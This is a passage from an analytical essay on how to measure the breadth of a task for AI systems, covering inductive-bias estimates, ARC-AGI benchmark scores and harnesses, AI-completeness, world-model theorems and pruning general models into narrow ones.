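The rules come from a *hypothesis space*, a very large set meant to contain every kind of model that anyone might reasonably use. For this space, Boopathy and colleagues used all functions that don't vary faster than a certain limit. For each benchmark, they used the distances between neighbouring examples to estimate how many dimensions the data vary in. They also estimated how fine a difference the solver has to notice. An approximate formula combines these two estimates with the number of categories, the number of training examples and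 the allowed error.

The number of dimensions matters most. If a solver has to distinguish ten steps along each dimension, specifying a function takes about 1,000 numbers for three dimensions, 10,000 for four and ten billion for ten.

The estimates rose from MNIST (handwritten digits) through CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) to ImageNet (far more varied photographs), at about $10^{41}$ bits. The estimate for Omniglot was much higher, at about $10^{145}$ bits, although its images are simple handwritten characters. In the Omniglot task, the learner sees one example of each of 20 characters and then has to recognise new drawings of them. It has to learn how to turn any such set of examples into a recogniser, and a set of 20 images can vary in many more ways than one image can.

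Omniglot's position fits a common intuition about breadth, since learning new characters from one example seems a more general skill than sorting photographs into fixed categories. The numbers are not believable as amounts of information that anyone must supply, because they far exceed the size of any practical model. Boopathy and colleagues say they were looking for general trends, not precise values.

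Adding noise to a task's inputs also raises the measure. In one test, a controller has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, but it sees the pole's angle and speed only through noise, so it may need several readings to choose a move. The measure grew exponentially with the number of readings. Adding random disturbances to ImageNet's pictures had a similarly drastic effect. Increasing the number of training examples by several orders of magnitude lowered the measure only a little, because an example restricts the function only near itself, while an inductive bias can restrict it everywhere.

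The result for noise is a reason to be cautious about using the measure to judge breadth. A controller can handle noisy readings by combining several of them, which is one extra technique, but a transcriber may need knowledge of the subject to make out a noisy recording. The measure rises in both cases because it depends on the number of dimensions, not on what the solver needs to deal with the noise.

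### Estimating the missing information by sampling

A later method replaces the upper bound with a direct estimate. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose a hypothesis space and a target error.
2. Draw many models from the space that fit the training data, or come close. For neural networks, this means training the same network repeatedly from different random starting points.
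3. Measure each model's error on the test cases.
4. Fit a smooth curve, a form of the chi-squared distribution, to those errors.
5. Read off the probability that a model reaches the target, and take its negative logarithm.

The curve is necessary because models that reach the target may be so rare that the sample contains none. The results below are in bits. The "kernel" space is a very broad set of smooth functions, and the "network" space is the set of functions that one fairly large neural network can represent.

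| Task | Upper bound from 2023 | Kernel space | Network space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

(The pendulum task differed somewhat between the two studies, and the later Omniglot task had five characters to tell apart instead of 20.)

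One bit for the pendulum means that half of the trained networks would reach the target, compared with about one in 200 billion for MNIST. The order of the four tasks is the same in every column, which is encouraging, but the gaps between them vary. Omniglot needs 51 times as much information as MNIST in the network space and only 1.1 times as much in the kernel space. An estimate of 2,857 bits also corresponds to a probability too small for any sample to check, so the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve far from the data.

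A more basic problem with using either method to measure breadth is that the information somebody has to supply for a task may be quite specialised, even if there is a lot of it. Boopathy and colleagues also calculated how much information particular designs contribute. On Omniglot, five methods made specifically for learning from a few examples supplied between 1,400 and 2,500 bits, roughly what the task needs. Those bits came from researchers who knew what sort of problem it was, so a high inductive bias complexity doesn't show that a task is broad.

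### Designing a test that stays new

Novelty may be part of what makes a task broad. In 2019, Chollet tried to design a task around it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few pairs of coloured grids, shown before and after the rule is applied, and then apply to another grid. The puzzles assume only what Chollet considers innate in humans, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry, and small numbers. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more intricate.

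ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the designers tried to keep the games new. They avoided making the games resemble existing video games, and left out letters, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also deliberately made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could be included only if at least two of them completed it.

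The designers also counted two games as too alike if a single program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is close to Chollet's idea, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose each game's solution has 1,000 lines and the two have 900 in common. A joint program needs 1,100 lines, which is only 45 per cent shorter than 2,000. The games therefore pass as distinct, even though someone who had solved the first would need to write only 100 new lines to solve the second.

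For a while, the new tests were very hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified by that December, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

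The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 took months. The best score at its release was 0.5 per cent, and two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In the table below, the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder and from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

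| Model | Standard setup | Setup with the provider's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These percentages measure how efficiently a player finishes levels, not the share of games won. The score for each level is the human baseline's number of moves divided by the player's, squared, so a model that finished every level in five times as many moves as the baseline would score 4 per cent. Early performance was dismal, but the formula made it look slightly worse than it was.

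### Where the higher scores came from

The hidden puzzles stayed the same while the scores rose, so the change must lie in the models or in the help they got.

Some of the models' progress on ARC-AGI-2 probably came from familiarity with similar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC data. Familiarity can help even if the hidden puzzles never leak. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the ones that worked, and can repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles are then still unique, but they are close to puzzles the model has trained on.

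Familiarity explains performance on ARC-AGI-3 less fully. The hidden games have little overlap with the public ones, and a good score requires learning each game efficiently while playing it. With the provider's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that it worked out the rules of a game and kept track of them in a compact notation it invented. The model may still have been trained on similar games, since developers had months to make them. But a model that had only memorised such games would probably not need to write down the rules of a new one.

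Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports further evidence that a system can achieve a lot by learning during the game. The system uses an openly available model and no training on the test games. It tries short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its best submissions scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard and 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's. Frieder attributes these results to many design choices together rather than to any single component. Those choices were made for ARC, though, so under the developer-aware formula the tasks were already less new to the system before its first move.

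A model's score can also depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around the model. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's alternative also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the standard harness and 98.0 per cent in the alternative. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness.

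I think that goes too far. Nearly the same features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, leaving it far below 99.9 per cent, so GPT-6 Astra must have been much better at using them. The features also contain no information about the games. They let a player remember what it has found out, which people can do without special software. A player with a good memory still has to discover every rule, so the features make the task easier but no less new.

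Other harnesses do reduce the novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one of the other games but stayed at 0.0 on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited the first game but not the second. In Chollet's terms, its builders had already written much of the solution for the first game. The size of the improvement doesn't show how much novelty the solver coped with, so measuring that requires knowing what the harness contains.

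Designers seem able to make a task new, but only to the solvers of the time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. A new task can also still be narrow in other respects. ARC Prize concedes that the games have a tightly limited format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and are much less open-ended than the real world.

### A measure of two things at once

The main objection to out-of-distribution demand is that it depends on the solver as well as the task, but breadth is supposed to be a property of the task alone. Adding one weekend's sales to the ticket machine's training data may reduce the generalisation difficulty from 0.3 to zero without changing the machine's job. By this measure, every task would get narrower as AI companies collected more data, and a law that exempted systems for narrow tasks would exempt more systems each year without being amended.

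The usual reply is to hold the solver fixed. We can compare two tasks by how much of each is new to the same reference solver, just as we can compare two hills by how long the same walker takes to climb them. Chollet's choice of reference is a solver with innate human knowledge and nothing else. Another is a cut-off date: the reference solver knows everything published by, say, the end of 2025. His formula also allows us to name a reference task in place of a solver, and ask how much of the solution to task $T_2$ is missing from the solution to task $T_1$:

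$$GD_{T_1 \to T_2} = \frac{H(\mathit{Sol}_{T_2} \mid \mathit{Sol}_{T_1})}{H(\mathit{Sol}_{T_2})}$$

How much of one task is new to someone who can do another depends on the two tasks and the skill they require, not on anybody's training data. Driving in Ireland is mostly familiar to someone who can drive in Sweden, and that will still be true in 2040.

Small systems with little or no learned history make convenient reference solvers because anyone can rerun them later, and their results won't change when the next large model comes out. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone in an hour and a half. It solved 44 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver that searches for short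 programs and uses no neural network. It scores 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles.

Fixing the solver makes it hard to separate novelty from difficulty, however. Vakde's network may do worse on ARC-AGI-2 because the rules are newer to it or because they are more intricate, and people also take about ten times as long over those puzzles. A cut-off date avoids the need to preserve an old system but is hard to enforce, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, which may include unpublished material. Chollet's human reference doesn't go out of date, but psychologists haven't settled what people know at birth, and AI systems start with quite different knowledge.

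The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison. Folding a fitted sheet is less new to most adults than reading an aircraft lease, but the reverse is true for a model trained only on text. Both rankings are valid, so a claim that one task is newer has to specify the solver. A fixed reference also becomes less informative over time about the systems people are using. If a regulator kept a solver from 2020 as the standard, its measurements would be consistent, but they would show how new each task was in 2020 rather than how new it is to current systems.

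### Novelty in the reference tasks

The reference solver is one that has learned from everything published by the end of 2025, including speech recordings and video filmed from moving cars.

Transcription contains little that is new to the solver if 10 per cent of the words may be wrong. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, or nine errors in an hour, a single new word can make the solver fail. For example, a doctor might mention a drug launched in 2026 ten times, and the solver might misspell it each time. However, the task's rules allow dictionaries, and an up-to-date one would list the drug. The solver then needs to recognise that it has heard an unfamiliar word and look it up, which is an old skill applied to a new name. How much of the task is out of distribution therefore depends on both the error limit and whether the dictionary is current.

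The drive from New York to San Francisco has fewer new situations than different ones. One of the 100 unusual kilometres imagined earlier had a mattress in the fast lane. The solver may never have seen a mattress there, but "slow down and go round it" works for ladders and sofas too, so the mattress adds nothing to the generalisation difficulty. The police officer who waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road may add something, because the right response contradicts a rule that almost every other kilometre supports. The whiteout in the mountains would also be new to a driver who had only driven in sunny weather.

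How new a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is to a solver depends almost entirely on the cut-off date for the solver's knowledge. A solver that knows only what people had published by the end of 2025 has no proof to copy, but if the date moves to the end of 2026, the task is hardly new at all. The reference task prevents this by withholding any existing proof. If only the final argument was new, which by Jay's count takes up 6.6 per cent of the original Lean proof, the generalisation difficulty would be about 0.07. This is a very rough guess, because line counts are a poor measure here and some of the tools were probably new as well. Even a small missing share can be very hard to find, since this one took mathematicians 167 years.

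Alignment research probably has the highest out-of-distribution demand of the four, because new AI systems can fail in ways that earlier research didn't cover. Nobody can calculate the share, because that would require solutions to problems that nobody has stated yet. A practical substitute is to give the solver the literature up to the end of 2025 and see which of the results that specialists confirmed in 2026 it can reach. Specialists would have to judge whether a different result is equally good, and the test leaves out problems that everybody missed. It would at least distinguish a solver that can extend the field from one that can only apply its existing methods.

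## Finding the least general solver that would do

How new a task is depends on who attempts it. Defining breadth by the least general solver removes that dependence, because it considers every possible solver at once. With the task's limits written in, the definition becomes

$$B_R(T) = \min\,\{\,G(s) : s \text{ meets the standard of } T \text{ within the limits } R\,\}$$

where $G$ is agent breadth and $R$ lists the time, storage, energy and help that the task allows.

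### Why the limits belong in the definition

Without $R$, every task with a finite number of situations would be narrow, because a table listing the correct response to each situation would pass. But such tables are usually too large to store. If a judge can type a message of 1,000 characters, each chosen from a set of 30, there are about $10^{1477}$ possible messages. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so any realistic limit on storage excludes the table.

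A storage limit doesn't help if the test is small and the solver's builder knows it in advance. If an exam for transcribers always uses the same 500 recordings, a file of 500 transcripts will pass. The task therefore has to include recordings that are new to the solver, and its description has to specify what information the solver may have beforehand.

$G$ has a less obvious loophole. Suppose a company takes a general AI model and adds a filter that refuses every request except transcription. This system is very narrow if we judge it by what it does for its users. The same trick would work for running a school or any other task that a general model can do, so all of these tasks would count as narrow. To close the loophole, $G$ has to include whatever a system could do after a small, fixed amount of adaptation, such as removing the filter or training it for another hour. The amount of adaptation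 to allow is a choice, but it should be the same for every solver being compared.

### Upper bounds are easier than lower bounds

Any solver that passes gives an upper bound on the breadth a task requires, because the minimum can't be higher than that solver's own breadth. Deep Blue did this for chess. A lower bound is a claim about every possible solver, including those nobody has thought of, so raising it takes an argument. New inventions can only lower the known upper bound. Decades of failure to build a specialist don't establish a lower bound either, and confident predictions that a task needed general intelligence have often been wrong.

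### AI-completeness

In computer science, reduction is the standard way to show that one problem is at least as hard as a whole class of others. Problem A *reduces* to problem B if a fast program can turn any instance of A into an instance of B whose answer gives the answer to the original. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A with little extra work. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and every other problem in NP reduces to it. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete.

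The term "AI-complete" was coined by analogy with "NP-complete". In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems that can't be solved without human-level AI, and gave seeing and using language as well as a human does as examples. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* defines the term formally, using an imaginary *human oracle*, a function that takes a string of text and returns any answer that the combined minds of all humans could produce. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if every other AI problem reduces to it.

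Yampolskiy then proves that the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is human, is AI-complete. The oracle passes by definition. Every AI problem has a text input and a text output, so it can be converted into a Turing test with little more than copying. The judge asks the input as a question and expects the output as the reply. Answering questions is also AI-complete if the questions can refer back to earlier ones. So is understanding speech, because a text-to-speech program can turn any written question into a spoken one.

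Chess fails the same test because a chessboard can't hold much information. Each of its 64 squares is empty or has one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most 237 bits, or about 30 characters of text, which is too little for most questions.

The proof's weakness is that it works only because the judge in the Turing test may ask anything. The test therefore already contains every AI problem as an instance, and counting its situations would have shown that it is broad. So the proof doesn't reveal hidden breadth in a task that looked narrow.

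Passing the test may also require less than the proof assumes. If the judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, most people will reply that they have no idea, and a machine can pass by saying the same, even though the reduction needs a correct answer. Yampolskiy distinguishes an oracle with the best human abilities from one that gives the average human answer. The proof covers every AI problem only if the judge expects answers of the first kind.

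Transcription is close to speech understanding, but the reduction doesn't normally carry over, because the correct transcript of a recorded question is the question, not its answer. Noise can change this. If a speaker says "the square root of 1,764 is forty-two" and a cough covers the last word, the transcriber has to work out the root to fill in the missing word. Almost any question with a short answer could be turned into a recording like this, so a standard that required every missing word would make transcription about as broad as answering questions. The reference task is much less demanding, since few recordings are like this and even the strictest tolerance allows nine errors an hour.

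*What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes, argues that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete. Its example is a system that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. The system may in some sense understand the mathematics, but it only accepts a text in one language and returns it in another. Nobody can ask it to prove a theorem, and getting it to use its understanding that way might itself be a hard problem. This is a good objection if $G$ covers only what the system does as delivered. If $G$ includes small adaptations, the translator's breadth depends on how much extra training it would need to prove theorems, which only an experiment could settle.

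### Goal-completeness

*Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (Liron, 2023) applies a similar idea to agents. An AI is *goal-complete* if it can take any goal and act effectively to achieve it, much as a universal computer can run any program.

One commenter objects that no agent does better than chance on average across all conceivable goals. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems of optimisation, because most conceivable goals specify some arbitrary arrangement of atoms. Liron replies that most conceivable programs are useless too, which doesn't make universal computers a useless idea, and that humans do far better than chance on a very broad range of goals. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the concept less precise, since somebody has to decide which goals count.

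Liron also predicts that AI will converge on goal-complete designs, as electronics converged on general-purpose chips. Even if that happens, it won't show that the tasks require such designs, because people can use a general solver for a narrow task simply because it is cheap. A modern microwave oven contains a chip that could run any program, but a clockwork timer would also work. The 1976 arcade game Breakout ran on circuits built for that game alone.

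### Does predicting text require a model of whatever produced it?

Language models start by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text that people have written. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, in reply to people who concluded that these models could never become more capable than the writers. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. Similarly, a predictor has to foresee experimental results that a scientist only had to copy down.

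Factoring is a single kind of calculation, so the factoring example shows that prediction can be difficult, but not that it is broad. The argument that it is broad depends on the variety of things that produce text, including experiments, lawsuits, chess games and quarrels. If predicting the text requires a model of each of these, a good predictor must be very general.

But "predict text" becomes a task only when somebody specifies how good the predictions must be. In reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Against an opponent who moves at random, a player who ignores the message wins a third of the games, while winning 40 per cent in the long run requires cryptanalysis. Jan Kulveit, also replying to Yudkowsky, adds that real predictors have limited computing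 power and would often waste it by trying to predict such details.

The usual standard for a language model is its average surprise per token, which rare failures barely affect. Suppose a model averages three bits per token over a million tokens, or three million bits in total, and 20 of those tokens are digits of prime factors. A solver that gave all ten possible digits equal probability would have 3.3 bits of surprise per digit, or about 66 bits for all 20. That is only 0.002 per cent of the total, so a solver that can't factor anything would score almost as well as one that can.

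A solver may also predict well without modelling the cause. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics. But the formulas that best described its force predictions made no physical sense and differed from one batch of solar systems to the next.

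Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models' next moves were nearly always legal. After further training to reconstruct the board, some models often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. These models had kept about as much information about the board as their original task needed.

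A transformer can learn the forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made three changes. They represented positions as continuous numbers instead of thousands of separate bins, added noise to the training examples, and let the model see only the most recent positions. With the first two changes and a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, but with a short history it computed forces, as Newton did. Either method predicts the orbit, so the task doesn't require knowledge of forces, but limiting the solver's memory can favour a method that uses them.

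Orbits have simple shapes and most text doesn't, so these experiments don't show that a curve-fitter could predict a novel. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that training on prediction can keep rewarding ability beyond the human level, but not how general a solver must be to reach any particular level of accuracy. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that developers now train models on synthetic data and feedback on the models' answers as well as human text.

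### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about every agent that reaches a certain level of competence, however it works inside. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The probabilities of what happens after each action never change.
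- The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the storeroom and then picking up a box, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The theorem then says that the agent's choices are enough to estimate the environment's transition probabilities. If $P$ is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate, then

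$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by pressing a blue button and then having the door open on at most $k$ of the next 50 pushes, or by pressing a red button and then having it open on more than $k$. A competent robot presses the button with the better odds, so it will press red if $k$ is 10 and blue if $k$ is 45. It switches at about 35, which is 70 per cent of 50. The experimenter can estimate the probabilities for every state and action this way, without looking inside the robot.

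For this door and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.65 at depth 2, which is nearly useless, but it falls to 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.0065 at depth 10,001. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 101 is 0.092. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has probability 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent needn't know that the outcome is possible.

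The formula divides by zero at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals all concern the result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem therefore does not cover short-sighted agents or tasks that consist only of immediate responses.

The assumptions may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and don't see the whole state. When agents choose at random but see the whole state,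 the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Another result in the paper requires competence only at goals that combine two subgoals, and its error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

How much this tells us about breadth depends on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous. In the theorem, it means the transition probabilities of one environment. For the experiment above, that is a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. A warehouse robot that meets the theorem's conditions must contain the transition probabilities for its warehouse, but it need not know anything about the world outside.

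Within the warehouse, the theorem does give a lower bound. Somebody could extract the probabilities, add a planning program and get a solver for any well-defined goal there, although the accuracy of the plans would depend on that of the estimates. If $G$ counts small adaptations and this is one of them, a robot that is competent at all these simple goals can't be narrow within its own environment.

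The theorem is less informative about a task with a single goal, such as one trip across a country, because the experimenter needs to see the agent choose between many goals. It also applies to a huge table of correct moves, since the same bets would reveal the probabilities. It shows that the information is somewhere in the agent's behaviour but, as Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

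### Cutting a general system down

Lowering an upper bound requires producing a narrower solver. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) compares several ways to do this. One is to train a small network from scratch on the narrow task. Another is distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A third is pruning, which removes parts of a large network, usually those that matter least to the task, and then trains what remains to recover lost performance.

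These methods were tested on two realistic tasks. In the first, a network had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning a network trained on all ten digits took less data than the other methods for a given final size, and only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The second task was predicting the next token in files of Python code. Pruning a language model with about a billion parameters also needed much less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach a given accuracy.

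These pruned networks are smaller but may not be much narrower. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the networks outside the chosen task. They also found that, after some further training, removing parts of the language model at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model evidently had no separate set of "Python neurons" that pruning could keep.

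They did test for leftover skills in an artificial task. They trained networks on two unrelated groups of skills, then tried to keep one group and remove the other. After ordinary pruning, a little training often brought back part of the unwanted group. When they first trained the network on the wanted group with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero, the unwanted group didn't come back. Testing for recovery in this way is right for an upper bound, because it shows what the solver could do after a small adaptation.

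### Learning a task and performing it

Another experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a narrow skill may need broad training. A network receives 64 bits and has to determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. There are four simple subtasks, each with its own four positions, and one combined subtask that uses all 16. Four extra bits indicate which subtask to do, but the network has to learn each subtask's positions from examples.

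| Training examples | Networks that learned the combined subtask |
| --- | --- |
| The four simple subtasks and the combined one | 27 of 40 |
| The combined subtask only | 0 of 40 |

Each network had up to two billion examples. The simple subtasks probably help because a network that has learned their four answers only has to combine them, instead of searching for all 16 positions at once. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

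Performing the combined subtask is still as narrow as a task can be, because a programmer who knows the 16 positions can write a one-line program that does it perfectly. The breadth of the least general system that can *perform* a task is therefore different from the breadth of the experience or learning method needed to *produce* such a system, and the definition of $B_R(T)$ covers only the first. This makes training on a wide range of material weak evidence that a task is broad, just as a surgeon's history lessons at school are no evidence that surgery requires history.

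Michaud and colleagues call their artificial task fairly contrived and don't know how often real skills have this structure. They also leave open whether today's models are general because they contain many separate skills or because they rely on one unified method. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to extract a specialist that is as good as the original. If the models rely on one method, a strong specialist may have to contain most of the general system.

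When a task keeps producing situations that nobody could prepare for, the solver has to learn while performing it. Learning and performing can then no longer be separated, so the solver's ability to learn counts towards the breadth of performing the task.

### Bounds for the reference tasks

The upper bound on transcription's breadth is low at the 10 per cent tolerance, because dedicated speech recognisers can turn clear recordings into text and do little else. The bound is less certain at 0.1 per cent. A recogniser that needs a general language model to choose between similar-sounding words is a much broader solver, but nobody has shown that a narrower one couldn't learn the necessary names and phrases.

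Michaud and colleagues point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. This suggests a fairly low upper bound on how general the solver must be. But a driving system establishes that bound for the trip from New York to San Francisco only if it can complete the whole journey, including refuelling and bad weather, without a person taking over. The world-model theorem gives no lower bound here, since the task has one destination and road conditions change.

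Claude, a general model, and Levent Alpöge produced the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. Together they give a high upper bound on how general a solver must be, which may be far above the true minimum. An extremely narrow program that checks every possible text in order of length would eventually find that proof or a shorter one, so any lower bound has to depend on the ten-year limit. Nobody has proved such a bound. A specialised prover might be enough, even if the only practical way to make it is to train a general model and then cut it down.

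Human specialists do alignment research, so the upper bound is roughly the generality of a capable adult with scientific training. Using a reduction to set a lower bound has the same weakness as the proof for the Turing test. It relies on the claim that almost any intellectual problem could come up in making AI systems reliable, so it makes the task broad by allowing any problem into it. If the task were limited to the problems that researchers have already stated, a collection of narrower tools might solve a large share of them, and the lower bound would depend on how many remained.

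## Choosing a measure when the measures conflict

Proving the Riemann hypothesis involves a single situation, yet the proof came from a very general AI model working with a mathematician. The measures disagree about whether this task is narrow or broad, so answering the question requires deciding which measure to trust.

### Five tests for a measure

A useful measure of breadth should pass five tests:

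1. Adding situations to the task never lowers it.
2. Rewording the task doesn't change it.
3. It doesn't depend on one particular solver.
4. People can estimate it before anyone has solved the task.
5. It predicts whether success carries over to other tasks.

The table applies them to one version of each measure.

| Measure | 1. Adding situations | 2. Rewording | 3. Any solver | 4. Estimate in advance | 5. Carry-over |
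| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds of situation | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Length of the shortest solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Number of abilities required at level 3 or more | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Partly |
| Share of the solution that is new to a reference solver | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Generality of the least general solver | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

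The share of new material fails the first test because it is a proportion. The swimming pool's ticket machine lacked 300 bits of a 1,000-bit solution. Suppose it must also sell snacks, which takes another 1,000 bits, all covered by its training. The share of new material drops from 0.3 to 0.15, although the machine has more to do. The Vendi score would also fail. Two unlike situations score 2, but adding eight copies of one of them lowers the score to 1.4. The table therefore uses a plain count of kinds.

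The four measures pass this test on the assumption that the solver must meet the standard in every situation. If the standard is an average error rate, adding a hundred clear recordings for every noisy one lets a transcriber meet it without handling the noisy ones, so the task does become less demanding.

Rewording a task's description affects the count of situations because someone has to choose the unit. The drive to San Francisco is one situation if we call it a trip, and 101 if we divide it into kilometres and group those that are alike. Rewording can also affect ability ratings. A rater may rate chess higher on modelling other minds if the description mentions outwitting an opponent rather than searching a tree of moves.

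Two measures depend on the solver. A profile based on human programmers lists planning, which an AI system may not need. Folding a fitted sheet is new to some solvers but not to others.

Three measures fail the fourth test, and the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample for each. In October 2026, nobody could have said how long its shortest proof was, what share of that proof would be new, or how general a solver had to be. The two measures that pass do so only for situations people can describe in advance, which excludes much of alignment research.

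Carry-over to other tasks is the hardest test to pass. Recognising 10,000 bird calls involves 10,000 kinds of situation, but a program that does it may be able to do nothing else. Reciting a billion random digits has a very long solution, but it also carries over to nothing. Success at new puzzles doesn't guarantee carry-over either. With its provider's memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

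Ability profiles do better, since Zhou and colleagues used them to predict language models' success on unfamiliar tasks with fair accuracy. The profiles are less reliable for specialists, because a program built only to continue letter series can meet every demand of those puzzles and still fail at another task with the same profile. Measuring a task's breadth by its least general solver passes almost by definition, because if every possible solver must be very general, anything that succeeds at the task can do many other things. But this measure doesn't identify which other things.

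The best definition of a task's breadth is therefore the generality of the least general system that can solve it, but this is also one of the hardest to measure. An ability profile is a more flawed definition, but people can produce one in an afternoon.

### Ranking the four reference tasks

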